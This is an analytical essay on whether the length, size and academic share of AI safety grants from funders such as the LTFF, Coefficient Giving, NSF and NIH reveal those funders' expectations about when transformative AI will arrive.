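If a funder offers longer grants after a grantee gets good results, its earlier short grants were probably meant to check the quality of the grantee's work and don't show that the funder had a short time horizon. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a three-year grant once it had decided to increase its support for MIRI, which is hard to reconcile with a horizon of only about a year.

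The LTFF's record is more ambiguous. It first funded Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, in April 2019, and was still funding him one year at a time in 2023–24, despite being consistently happy with his progress. This fits a policy of annual checks, but the fund was also short of money. Zhang and colleagues report that it raised its standards several times because of cash problems, which were worst around September 2023. A fund unsure of next year's donations has good reason not to promise three-year grants.

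There is some evidence that the Long-Term Future Fund's managers could look further ahead when the work required it. The fund's fictionalised list of applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected included both a six-month stipend to continue a researcher's work and $175,000 for three years of a doctorate. The list does not show which of the two the fund accepted, but if both were close to the threshold, the managers did not rule out a three-year commitment on principle.

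Support spells therefore show better than grant terms how long a funder stays with good work, but they do not directly show its AI timeline. Suppose two funders both make six-month grants and renew them with a probability of 0.75 until transformative AI arrives. Under the constant-hazard model, a funder with a median timeline of three years should expect to support each recipient for about 1.5 years, and one with a median of twenty years for about 1.9. But until transformative AI arrives, both will renew three quarters of their grants, and their support spells will average two years. Renewals would show the difference in their beliefs only if it affected which grants they renewed, for example if the funder with the short timeline stopped supporting slow research.

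## What do grant size and the academic share of awards add?

Average grant size ranges from about $26,000 to nearly $2 million across AI safety funders. A funder that expects transformative AI soon, and so spends faster without hiring many more staff, should make larger grants. But size also depends on how long a grant lasts and whom it supports, and these explain most of the differences between funders.

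### How large the grants are

In NSF's plan for fiscal year 2025, the median annualised size of a research grant was $154,200 and the mean was $192,400. The mean is the fairer figure to compare with other funders, because most of them publish only how much they gave and how many grants they made, which is not enough to calculate a median. The average NSF grant lasts 3.0 years, so its total value is roughly $577,000.

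The LTFF's grants, of which there were at least 820, totaled just under $35 million and averaged about $42,000. In the eleven months to March 2024, the mean was $38,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 88 recommendations in 2025 averaged $390,000, including matching pledges. If recipients had raised none of the matching money, the mean would have been about $280,000.

In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for 27 AI safety projects, an average of about $370,000 each (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). The average is probably a little higher, because Schmidt Sciences later put the total at "more than $10 million". The projects could also get computing from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models, which would make the support worth more than the cash.

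Mean grant size can only be roughly estimated for Coefficient Giving and Manifund. Public listings suggest that Coefficient Giving made about 226 AI safety grants in 2025, worth about $400 million, for a mean of $1.8 million. Using Coefficient Giving's own total of $351 million lowers the mean to $1.6 million, but that total may cover a different set of grants. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 worth roughly $6 million, for a mean of $26,000.

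The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that £27 million was available for the first round of the Alignment Project, which implies about £450,000 per project. This may be too high, because AISI may not have awarded the full amount. Its earlier seed grants for systemic safety were worth at most £200,000 each, which matches the plan reported in Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* to fund about 20 projects from an initial £4 million.

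| Grants | Number | Mean total | Term | Mean per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF research grants, 2025 plan | 5,800 | About $577,000 | 3.0 years on average | $192,400 |
| Schmidt Sciences safety projects, 2025 | 27 | At least $370,000 | Not published | Unknown |
| Alignment Project, first round | 60 | About £450,000 | 6 to 24 months recommended | £225,000 to £900,000 |
| AISI systemic safety, seed grants | 20 | At most £200,000 | 12 months | At most £200,000 |
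| Coefficient Giving, AI safety, 2025 | About 226 | $1.6–1.8 million | Varies | Unknown |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | 88 | $390,000 | None stated | Unknown |
| LTFF, 2023–24 | 141 | $38,000 | 5.9 months on average, where stated | About $77,000 |
| Manifund, 2025 | About 234 | $26,000 | Varies | Unknown |

### Why total size misleads

The average NSF grant is worth about fifteen times as much as the average LTFF grant, but it also lasts about six times as long, so NSF pays only about 2.5 times as much per year. The LTFF's annual figure is approximate because a third of the grants it listed have no stated term. Still, the difference in length accounts for most of the difference in total size, so an outsider who treated the two as independent evidence about a funder's timeline would be counting much of the same evidence twice.

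NSF's plans show the same overlap. Its 2027 budget request would raise the mean annual grant size by 14%, to $218,800, and the average length from 3.0 to 3.2 years. Together they would raise the average total per grant by about 21%, to roughly $700,000, with about a third of the increase coming from the extra length.

The request also shows that large grants are not always a sign of fast spending. NSF would make larger grants while cutting their number by nearly two thirds. A funder with less money may choose to support fewer projects and give each one more.

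Annualised size is a better measure than total size, but calculating it requires knowing the grant's term. Schmidt Sciences' 27 safety projects received an average of about $123,000 a year each if they lasted three years, well below NSF's mean, but $370,000 if they lasted one year, nearly twice NSF's mean. When the terms are known, annualising can distinguish grants with similar totals. Coefficient Giving's support for Redwood Research and for Epoch AI totals about $70 million each, but Redwood receives $35 million a year and Epoch $23 million.

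Dividing a grant's size by its length does not completely remove the effect of length, since Myers and Tham found that longer grants were also larger per year. The result also depends on whether a database records the whole award or only one year's payment. In fiscal year 2025, NIH made fewer new awards at a higher average cost. NIH thinks this was partly because it paid for more of them in advance. Annual payments would therefore look larger after that change even if the projects had stayed the same.

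### People, laboratories and organisations

A grant's size per year mostly reflects whether the recipient is a person, a laboratory or an organisation. The LTFF's $77,000 a year is about the cost of supporting one independent researcher. An NSF grant typically pays for part of a professor's research group, including students, and for some of the university's overheads. Coefficient Giving's largest grants pay for whole organisations.

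Funders with different missions pay similar amounts for similar recipients. Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 program, which supports researchers working to make AI benefit society, was to give 28 fellows in 2025 a total of more than $18 million over three years, according to New India Abroad's *Indian origin researchers win Schmidt Sciences AI2050 fellowships*. That is about $214,000 a year each, 11% above NSF's mean, although the seven senior fellows may receive more than the 21 early-career fellows. Even the LTFF paid at about this rate when it funded more than one person's living costs, as in its six-month grant to Palisade Research, which was worth $196,000 on an annual basis.

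A single funder can also offer grants of very different sizes at the same time. Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call for AI safety research offered awards of up to $1 million and awards of $1 million to $5 million. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences- Science of Trustworthy AI* lists the same term of one to three years for both. A three-year award could therefore be worth $300,000 or $1.5 million a year without any difference in the funder's beliefs.

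Among effective-altruist funders, grant size largely reflects a division of labour. EA Funds says that many large funders consider only grants above a certain size, and it sees its role as making the small first grants that new organisations need before a large funder will consider them. Coefficient Giving's mean grant is about 70 times Manifund's. In the simple spending model, a donor with a median timeline of three years should spend only about 6.6 times as large a share of its capital as a donor with a median of twenty years. The differences in these funders' roles are therefore large enough to hide any effect of their timelines on grant size.

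A grant's apparent size can also depend on whose records an outsider checks. TRAILS, a research institute on trustworthy AI whose members include the University of Maryland, has a $20 million award from NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory. TRAILS passes some of its money on to teams of researchers, and in one recent round it gave them just over $515,000 in grants of $40,000 to $160,000. An outsider would find one very large grant in NSF's records but several small ones in the institute's.

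Overheads complicate comparisons between universities and other recipients. If a university adds 50% to the direct cost of research to pay for buildings and administration, a $600,000 grant leaves $400,000 for the research itself. Schmidt Sciences limits overheads to 10% of the award in its 2026 call (*Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026), so the same grant would provide at least $540,000 for research. An independent researcher may have almost no overheads.

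Following one funder and one type of recipient over several years would be a fairer test of timelines, but the amount a fund pays a full-time independent researcher each year, for example, would mostly depend on salaries and living costs. A fund in a hurry would be more likely to support twice as many researchers than to pay each of them twice as much, which would leave its average grant unchanged.

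### Measuring the academic share

The academic share is the proportion of a funder's awards that go to universities for more than twelve months. It can be measured by number of awards or by money:

$$A_{\text{count}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i d_i,\qquad A_{\text{money}}=\frac{\sum_i V_i u_i d_i}{\sum_i V_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of awards and $V_i$ is the total value of award $i$. The variable $u_i$ is 1 if a university receives the award and 0 otherwise, and $d_i$ is 1 if the planned term is longer than twelve months and 0 otherwise.

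In the estimates below, a joint project counts as a university award if a university is listed first, but an award to a research institute separate from a university does not. If some awards have no exact term, the estimate is a range, from the share if all of them are too short to the share if all of them are long enough.

The UK AI Security Institute's systemic safety programme is the easiest to count because the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 projects with the organisations running them. Universities lead 17, or 85%. The other three are led by the Alan Turing Institute, the company Newtons Tree, and the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. But C2D3 records that these were 12-month grants, so the academic share is zero by both measures. If the definition said "at least twelve months", the share by count would be 85%.

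The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, provides a smaller example. The Cooperative AI Foundation listed five recent grants in July 2025, with amounts but only calendar years for dates:

| Recipient | Amount | Years | University? | Longer than 12 months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | $150,974 | 2024–2025 | Yes | Possibly |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | 2025–2026 | No | Possibly |
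| Uppsala University | 639,830 SEK | 2025–2026 | Yes | Possibly |
| Harvard University | $213,707 | 2024–2027 | Yes | Yes |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 373,000 SEK | 2025 | No | No |

Only the Harvard grant is certain to count, because a grant marked "2024–2025" could run for three months over the new year or for almost two years. The academic share by count is therefore between one in five and three in five. At $1.35 to the pound and 9.6 Swedish kronor (SEK) to the dollar, roughly the rates at the time, the five grants were worth about $571,000. The Harvard grant made up 37% of this, and all three university grants made up 76%. The share by money is higher than by count because the longest grant is also the largest.

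These ranges leave out four grants that the foundation made in 2025 but had not yet published. With them included, the academic share by count could be anywhere from one in nine to seven in nine, depending on who received them and for how long.

Schmidt Sciences' 27 safety projects are harder to classify because its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* gives their titles but not their institutions, amounts or terms. Its *Awardees* list names about 60 recipients across all rounds of the programme, also without institutions. Other announcements identify a few institutions. Adams (2025), in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, reports that two of the projects are at the University of Illinois. The original announcement places one recipient at Carnegie Mellon, one at Princeton and one at Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

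At least four of the 27 projects (15%) have a university-based leader, and as many as 26 could. The true number is probably near 26, because the programme aimed partly to make more use of academic expertise. An outsider could narrow the range by looking up every recipient, but would still need to know the grants' terms.

The terms raise a further problem, because Schmidt Sciences pays for large multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts. It expects to provide the later gifts if the work goes well but warns that they are "not assured". A three-year university project counts towards the academic share if an outsider classifies it by its planned end date, but none of its gifts counts if a database lists each as a separate award. The planned end date is the better choice, because the later gifts resemble continuation payments more than renewals.

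The LTFF's records give only an upper limit on the academic share of its awards. Every grant with a stated term in its 2023–24 table is too short to count. If the other 41 were all long university awards, the academic share would be 34% by count. The real figure is certainly far lower, since at least some of the 41 were short or went to people outside universities. The measure also misses the two one-year grants towards doctorates, which are the sort of slow investment in people it is meant to detect.

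### Does a low academic share indicate a short timeline?

In theory, a funder with a short timeline should give less to universities, because academic training takes years. But once a funder has chosen a university, the university partly determines how long the award lasts. Schmidt Sciences prefers to commit one year at a time, but it will consider paying for several years of a postdoctoral job in advance if the university must have that money before it can advertise the job. Schmidt Sciences says French law can require this. Two equally good projects in the same call could therefore receive commitments of different lengths because one is in France.

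A funder may also choose universities for reasons that have little to do with timelines. Schmidt Sciences calls academics "underleveraged" in AI safety. It points out that the leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models but have weaker commercial reasons to do basic research with distant or widely shared benefits. A funder could accept this argument whether it expected transformative AI in five years or in fifty.

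Eligibility rules affect the academic share too. Schmidt Sciences requires the organisation receiving its money to be a charity or the equivalent, and does not let companies lead projects. The LTFF could pay individuals directly, and many of its grants went to them. Independent researchers could apply to the Alignment Project, but AISI expected to pair them with an organisation that would receive and manage the grant. If that organisation was a university, a database might record the award as academic even though the researcher had no academic job.

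A funder with a very long timeline might still have a low academic share if it gives its money to independent organisations to avoid universities' overheads, slow agreements or tiresome rules. Schmidt Sciences has to check that a foreign institution is equivalent to a US charity. If nobody has done this before, it can take up to 90 days, which is half the length of a typical LTFF stipend. In the Alignment Project, the agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university.

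University research can also be useful quickly. Twelve of the 27 titles in Schmidt Sciences' first group of safety projects mention agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. These projects include work on agents' reliability and on attacks against agents that operate computers. A later group of 20 projects concerns the extra computation that recent models do while working out an answer. Much of this research could matter within a year or two, so using the academic share of awards to measure a funder's patience would make the funder look more patient than its choice of topics suggests.

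These problems affect comparisons between funders more than comparisons of one funder over time. A funder's eligibility rules, overhead policy and relations with universities usually change slowly. If its academic share falls sharply while these stay the same, a shorter timeline is a more plausible explanation than it would be for a share that had always been low.

The academic share of awards can also fall because a funder's total grows, even if universities receive as much as before. Suppose Coefficient Giving gave 20% of its $351 million for AI safety in 2025, or about $70 million, to long university awards. If it gave the same $70 million in 2026 and its total rose to $1 billion, the academic share would drop to 7%. That drop may reflect independent organisations' ability to absorb new money faster than universities can hire, rather than a shorter time horizon.

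Changes in the applicant pool can also affect the academic share of awards. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and funded 60 projects. If universities' share of applications fell between rounds, their share of awards could fall even if AISI judged proposals as before. An outsider would therefore want to compare the success rates of universities and other applicants. The best evidence of a shorter timeline would be a falling success rate for long university proposals but not for short proposals from the same universities.

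## What besides timelines decides how long a grant runs?

An accounting change can make a funder's grants look several times larger even if its plans stay the same. The clearest recent case is in medical research, where NIH in 2025 began charging the full cost of many more multi-year grants to their first year's budget, a practice known as up-front, forward or multiyear funding. *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026), from the Association of American Medical Colleges, which represents medical schools, counts 1,067 project grants funded this way in fiscal year 2024, costing $960 million, and more than 2,000 in fiscal year 2025, costing $2.2 billion. The counts include new grants and renewals but not continuation payments.

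NIH continued the practice in 2026. AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) estimates that it cost about $1.9 billion that year, down slightly from a revised $2.1 billion in 2025. Up-front grants made up 10% of new and renewed project grants in 2024, 25% in 2025 and 22% in 2026.

### What changed and what did not

An NIH grant has a project period, which is its planned term, and a budget period, which is the part for which NIH has already committed money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026), most project periods lasted several years, often four or five, while the budget period was usually twelve months. Up-front funding extends the budget period to match the project period without changing how many years of work the laboratory plans.

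Suppose an agency has $50 million a year and makes only five-year grants, each costing $500,000 a year. If it pays annually, it has 100 active grants. Continuation payments for 80 of them take $40 million, and the remaining $10 million starts 20 new ones. Now the agency decides to pay for every new grant up front. Each one costs $2.5 million in its first year, so $10 million starts only four. As the old grants end, they free money for new ones:

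| Year of the new policy | Continuation payments | Left for new grants | New grants | Active grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $40 million | $10 million | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | $40 million | $10 million | 4 | 84 |
| 2 | $30 million | $20 million | 8 | 72 |
| 3 | $20 million | $30 million | 12 | 64 |
| 4 | $10 million | $40 million | 16 | 60 |
| 5 | $0 | $50 million | 20 | 60 |

From the fifth year, the agency again starts 20 grants a year, but by then it has awarded 40 fewer grants than it would have without the policy, and it does not get back to 100 active grants until the ninth year. In a database of yearly commitments, the size of a new grant rises from $500,000 to $2.5 million in the first year of the policy, although every grant still lasts five years and pays for the same amount of work each year.

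NIH changed only some of its grants, so the effect on its figures was smaller. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) reports that the number of new and renewed project grants fell by 20.5%, from 10,265 to 8,161, although total spending on project grants rose by 3%. The average project grant grew by 8.9%, to $675,426. This average appears to include continuation payments, because dividing total spending by it gives about 39,000 grants, far more than the 8,161 new and renewed ones. The increase is much larger without those payments. Times Higher Education's *US science budgets have been spared. So why is no one celebrating?* cites a New York Times analysis in which competitive NIH grants averaged $472,000 each during the first six months of the fiscal year and more than $830,000 after that.

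Up-front funding probably explains most of the fall in the number of grants. Berg's figures imply that NIH committed about $1 billion more to grants' later years in 2025 than in 2024. At the average grant size for 2024, that money would have paid for the first year of about 1,650 more grants, while the actual fall was 2,104. The estimate is rough because Berg includes other types of grant. According to AAMC, the number of competitive grants of all types recovered in 2026 to within 2% of its 2024 level. Up-front funding would be expected to lead to such a recovery, because NIH owes less on older grants once it has paid for them in advance.

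A similar change at NSF shows the difference between committing money and paying it out. NSF's Graduate Research Fellowships give doctoral students three years of support. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks disruption to federal research grants, found that NSF committed $112,149 per new fellowship in 2024 and $257,831 in 2025, when it began to commit all three years at once. The totals include some money for existing fellows, so the comparison is not exact. Over the same period, payments to universities for the programme rose by only 6%, and NSF cut the number of new fellowships from 2,036 to 1,500. Each fellowship still provided three years of support, but the rise in commitments per student could be mistaken for a sign that NSF had become far more generous or more patient.

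Up-front funding therefore inflates annualised size if an outsider treats all the money committed in a year as support for that year. It also inflates the grant term if the outsider measures it by the budget period, which jumps from one year to four or five. The academic share can also jump, because a university grant with a twelve-month budget period would not count as a multi-year award until NIH paid for it up front. Using the planned term avoids the last two errors, and dividing the whole planned budget by that term avoids the first.

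Comparisons between agencies have the same problem even when neither changes its rules. NSF has long funded most of its grants up front, according to Grant Witness. A three-year project costing $600,000 would usually appear in NSF's records as a single commitment, but under NIH's traditional rules it would appear as three commitments of about $200,000.

Ross (2026), in *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations*, avoids this distortion by counting each grant's whole expected budget on the date of the award. By this measure, NSF's new projects in 2025 were worth about $6 billion, over 25% less than in 2024, even though it spent its full appropriation of $8.2 billion. Ross attributes part of the drop to NSF paying later instalments of existing grants early instead of making new ones.

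The amount of up-front funding depends on the definition. AAMC counts only project grants whose budget and project periods match exactly and exceed one year. Berg counts every kind of new or renewed grant with a budget period longer than 12.1 months, and finds an increase from $1.40 billion to $3.61 billion. The amount also more than doubled by AAMC's count.

### Why NIH did it

NIH gives a budgeting reason for funding grants up front. When it pays annually, earlier grants take up much of each year's money before it can consider new ones. NIH says up-front funding increases flexibility by "no longer encumbering large portions of each year's appropriation." AAMC's *NIH Forward Funding* quotes this passage and NIH's fiscal year 2027 proposal to fund all new and renewed project grants up front.

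AAMC's analyses give a more immediate reason, which is that NIH had to commit its money before the fiscal year ended in September. After months of delays and cancellations, its commitments in early summer 2025 were about 20% behind the previous year's. Most of the increase in up-front funding came in the last three months of the fiscal year, when paying for several years at once let NIH commit a great deal of money before the deadline. ACT for NIH (2025), an advocacy group, attributes the policy to the White House budget office. Berg suspects it was a pretext for cutting research, since the administration proposed it alongside a 40% cut to NIH's budget.

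These explanations differ on motives, but none requires NIH to have changed its mind about how soon research will pay off. If a funder's measured grant size can nearly double within a year for reasons like these, an outsider should check the funder's accounting rules before looking for a change in its beliefs.

An accounting rule could eventually affect planned terms as well. If an agency pays for a grant up front, a fifth year costs as much in the current budget as the first, whereas it would cost nothing in that budget if the agency paid annually. Paying up front therefore gives an agency short of money a reason to prefer shorter grants. R21s, NIH's two-year exploratory grants, rose from just under half of up-front project grants in 2025 to 56% in 2026. This could be an early sign of such a preference, but it may only mean that NIH chose its cheapest grants to fund up front. Congress had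 limited the total for 2026 to the previous year's amount.

### Cash in the bank

A fund that relies on donations can safely promise only the money it already has. In early July 2023, the LTFF had about $993,000 in reserve, after spending about $1 million a month from March to May. It had paid Logan Smith $40,000 for six months. At that rate, the reserve could have supported 24 researchers for six months or four for three years. Three-year grants to even a few people would have left almost nothing for other applicants until more donations arrived.

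The fund's managers could not be sure when that would be. Open Philanthropy had provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, and the LTFF was trying to become more independent of it. For the next six months, Open Philanthropy would add two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million, so the fund's income depended heavily on how much those donors gave. In the meantime, the managers put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met their standard.

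A fund with low reserves tends to make grants that are shorter and smaller in total. Its renewal rate can also fall, because if it raises its standards it will turn down some grantees whose work is as good as before. But low reserves cannot fully explain the LTFF's six-month stipends, because its managers were already defending short grants in 2020.

A foundation with a large endowment can promise money years ahead without waiting for donations. Even if HHMI and the LTFF had identical AI timelines, HHMI could much more easily offer a seven-year appointment.

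### Too few grantmakers

A funder with plenty of money but few staff has the opposite incentive. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving told potential applicants for its AI grantmaking jobs that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If it failed to fill one of these jobs, that money would usually stay in an account for another year.

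Suppose a grantmaker wants to support 30 organisations with $2 million a year each. This takes 30 investigations a year if each grant is $2 million for one year, but only ten if each is $6 million for three years. A grantmaker short of staff therefore has reason to make longer grants with larger totals, even if the amount per year stays the same. This is another reason to prefer annualised size to total size when looking for signs of urgency.

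Staff shortages can also delay renewals. When a critic asked why Coefficient Giving did not give more money to well-known safety organisations, one of its grantmakers replied that some were waiting for staff to consider a renewal or a larger grant. Others, the grantmaker said, had found soon after receiving a grant that they could use more money, but staff could not reconsider every grantee every few months. An outsider who saw a gap between two grants might wrongly infer that the funder had lost confidence in the recipient.

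How severe the shortage is depends partly on how a funder wants to work. The same critic pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits temporary evaluators, who direct millions of dollars after investigating for a month or two. The grantmaker answered that new staff at Coefficient Giving would spend much of their time planning and finding people to start new organisations, which takes far longer than assessing applications. Two funders with the same timeline and budget could therefore have very different amounts of staff time for renewals.

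### Annual budgets and cancellation

The end date of a public grant is uncertain because continuation payments are not guaranteed. They depend on money from Congress, which may not decide on a budget until well into the fiscal year. The 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, but the Senate committee responsible for NIH's budget had only just released its bill when KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026) appeared on 18 November.

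Delays like this also make part-year figures unreliable. A government shutdown lasted from 1 October to 11 November 2025, and by the end of November NIH had committed only about 5% as much grant money as by the same point in each of the two previous years. It caught up later, committing $6.6 billion in August 2026 alone. *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reported that in September the number of NSF research grants was still more than 40% below recent years.

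Cancellation used to be a negligible risk. NIH ended fewer than six grants early between 2012 and January 2025, according to a Supreme Court dissent by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cited by the Congressional Research Service. By April 2026 the government had terminated 1,392 NIH grants with $539 million still unspent, though it later reinstated many terminated or paused grants. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* counts more than 3,800 NIH and NSF grants that the administration terminated or froze during 2025. Courts ordered many reinstated, but about 2,600 were still frozen or cancelled, according to a Nature analysis cited by Times Higher Education.

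The 1,392 terminations equal about 2% of the grants that NIH used to award in a year. The formula for the share of a grant that falls before transformative AI arrives also works for the risk of cancellation. If a five-year grant has a 2% chance of cancellation each year, the recipient should expect it to last 4.8 years. But the risk varies, because the administration singled out particular subjects. At 20% a year, the recipient should expect the grant to last only about three years, which is almost the same as the part of the grant that a funder with a median AI timeline of three years expects to fall before transformative AI. A researcher in a politically unpopular field could therefore have good reason to choose quick projects, whatever they or NIH believed about AI.

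With up-front funding, a recipient no longer depends on next year's budget, but the money stays in the US Treasury until the recipient spends it, as Berg notes, and the government can still cancel the grant. The planned term of a public grant therefore overstates how long the recipient can count on support. If a database replaces planned end dates with cancellation dates, the average term will fall, and an outsider might mistake a political decision for a shorter time horizon.

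### New recipients and old habits

Funders often give short grants to people and organisations they do not know well, as Coefficient Giving does with first grants for AI governance. Foundations outside AI safety do the same. In *From Belief to Practice*, Smith (2026) describes how the Luther I. Replogle Foundation tried multi-year grants in 2007, pulled back during the economic downturn, and reintroduced them years later, starting with three-year grants to a small group of organisations it had long supported and trusted.

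A funder that gives newcomers shorter grants will have a lower average term when it supports many of them. Suppose a funder always gives one year to new recipients and three years to established ones. If new recipients rise from 20% to 60% of its grants, the average term falls from 2.6 years to 1.8, even though the funder still treats each group the same way. A shorter AI timeline could be the cause if it led the funder to expand quickly, but so could a large donation or many good applicants.

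One-year grants are also common in philanthropy generally. The research organisation Candid asked 2,156 US foundations, mostly large ones, about the grants they had made in fiscal year 2022, and 527 replied. Sato (2025) reports in *Where do foundations stand on multiyear funding?* that 67% had made at least one multi-year grant. But of the 279 private foundations that had made multi-year grants and gave usable answers, only 74 (27%) said these grants were at least half of their total, and 81 (29%) said they were less than 10%.

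The survey let foundations define "multiyear" for themselves. Some counted any grant longer than twelve months, others only those longer than eighteen, and some included extensions. One foundation did not guarantee funding from year to year but had supported most of its grantees for over 20 years. Its time horizon would appear to be one year if measured by grant length, but decades if measured by how long it supported grantees.

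Smaller foundations rely on one-year grants even more for general support, which pays an organisation's overall costs. In a 2026 survey by Exponent Philanthropy, an association for funders with few staff, 80% of foundations made one-year general support grants and 32% made multi-year ones. Smith puts the average multi-year grant at nearly $68,000 over three years and the average one-year grant at about $51,000. The multi-year grants were therefore less than half as large per year, the reverse of what Myers and Tham found for research grants.

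Smith attributes the preference for one-year grants mainly to habit. Boards worry about committing money through an economic downturn, and staff are used to annual budgets and yearly grant rounds. A one-year general support grant from an effective-altruist funder is shorter than the three-year norm in academic research but ordinary among American foundations, which are the better comparison when the recipient is an independent non-profit.

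The custom may be weakening. *Flexible, Reliable Funding*, by the grantmakers' association GEO, reports that the proportion of surveyed funders giving any multi-year support rose from 79% in 2017 to 87% in 2025. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health funder, now has a median grant term of two years and is aiming for three, because it wants to give grants in the form that helps recipients most. In another survey, of 227 foundation leaders, 28% said their foundations were making more multi-year grants than in previous years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. An AI safety funder that also lengthened its grants over this period might have been following a trend in philanthropy rather than expecting transformative AI to take longer.

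| Cause | Measure it distorts | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Up-front funding | Size per year, if based on yearly commitments | Up |
| Up-front funding | Term and academic share, if based on budget periods | Up |
| Low cash reserves | Term, total size and renewal rate | Down |
| Too few grantmakers | Term and total size | Up |
| Too few grantmakers | Renewal rate | Down while grantees wait |
| Annual budgets and cancellation | Planned term, as a guide to actual support | Up |
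| Many new recipients | Average term | Down |
| Custom of one-year grants | Term | Down, though support may last decades |

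## Did one funder's grants get shorter when its timelines did?

Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants do not seem to have become shorter after the head of its AI work began to expect transformative AI sooner. Those with published terms still last two or three years, but they are much larger than before, and the funder approves them faster. Even a comparison within one funder cannot rule out the effects of other changes there, such as new staff or new money.

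### The change in belief

Emily Oehlsen, the funder's president, wrote its September 2026 statement on scaling up AI and biosecurity work, according to Coefficient Giving's newsletter. "My own timelines have also shortened," she wrote, citing rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write code, the revenue growth of the leading AI companies, and her own daily use of AI. She said many experts now thought transformative AI might arrive within a few years. She was uncertain, but thought most of the funder's work was worth doing even if transformative AI came much later.

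Oehlsen gave no dates, so we don't know how much the funder's timelines shortened, and the case for shorter grants depends heavily on that. Under the constant-hazard model, if the median fell from twenty years to ten, the useful share of a two-year grant would fall only from 97% to 93%, which is almost no reason to change a contract. If the median fell to three years, the useful share would fall to 80%.

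The timing is also unclear. Oehlsen had led the AI and biosecurity work for 18 months, since about March 2025, and described changing how her teams worked throughout that period. According to Coefficient Giving's staff profile *Emily Oehlsen*, she had previously led its work on global health and farm animal welfare. March 2025 is therefore a reasonable line between "before" and "after", but it marks a change of leader as well as of belief. A new leader might have preferred larger grants and quicker approvals whatever she thought about AI.

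### The same recipients, before and after

In August 2022, Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, gave Redwood Research $10.7 million over 18 months. Its 2026 recommendation of more than $70 million for Redwood covers two years, so the term is six months longer and the amount per year is about five times as large. Two other rounds of support, $9.42 million in 2021 and $5.3 million in 2023, have no published term.

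Epoch AI's term also grew, from two years to three. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* records $4.13 million over two years, or about $2.1 million a year. The $68 million renewal provides $22.7 million a year, about eleven times as much. Because the earlier grant overlapped with others, a better baseline is Epoch AI's total funding from Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists eight payments between June 2022 and July 2026, worth $25.1 million, or nearly $6 million a year, which makes the increase closer to fourfold.

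One of those payments, $6.9 million in April 2023, has no published term. In its impact report for 2022, Epoch had asked donors for $6.07 million to cover two years from October 2023, so the payment was probably meant to last about that long.

A few other grants from the same funder have published terms. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to align AI with human interests, received two years of support in 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that works on making AI trustworthy, received three years of support in September 2025 (Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*). Kairos, which recruits and trains people for AI safety work, announced $50 million for two years in 2026. Adding the earlier grants to MIRI, AI Impacts and GovAI gives this list:

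| Recipient | Year | Term | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2017 | 3 years | $1.25 million |
| AI Impacts | 2018 | 2 years | $50,000 |
| Redwood Research | 2022 | 18 months | $7.1 million |
| Alignment Research Center | 2022 | 2 years | $625,000 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2 years | $310,000 |
| GovAI | 2024 | 3 years | $200,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 or 2025 | 2 years | $2.1 million |
| *After March 2025* | | | |
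| FAR.AI | 2025 | 3 years | $9.6 million |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | 2 years | Over $35 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 3 years | $22.7 million |
| Kairos | 2026 | 2 years | $25 million |

The median term is two years for the seven earlier grants and two and a half for the four later ones. With so few grants, that half-year difference means little, but there is no sign of a move to one-year contracts. Good Ventures says Epoch's earlier grant was awarded in February 2025, while Epoch lists the same sum under April 2024, but both dates fall before the dividing line.

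Recipients' records could give the opposite impression. Epoch lists $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving for October 2026, almost exactly a third of the renewal, so it is probably the first of three yearly instalments. An outsider who mistook it for a complete grant would miss the three-year commitment. Something similar may have happened with Redwood. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) puts Redwood's grant at $36 million in a headline, about half of what Coefficient Giving reports for two years.

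### What the named grants leave out

Oehlsen chose her examples for a public post that also invited people to found new organisations. Large, long commitments suit that purpose, since a founder is more likely to leave a good job if a funder offers several years of support. The examples also favour trusted recipients such as Redwood and Epoch, which had both received support for years.

The list leaves out most of the money. The 2026 grants to Redwood, Epoch and Kairos total about $188 million, with a value-weighted average term of 2.4 years. If the rest of the roughly $1 billion expected for AI safety that year went to one-year grants, the overall average would be only about 1.3 years. The named grants show that the funder still makes long commitments to some of its favourite organisations, but it may have shifted to short terms elsewhere.

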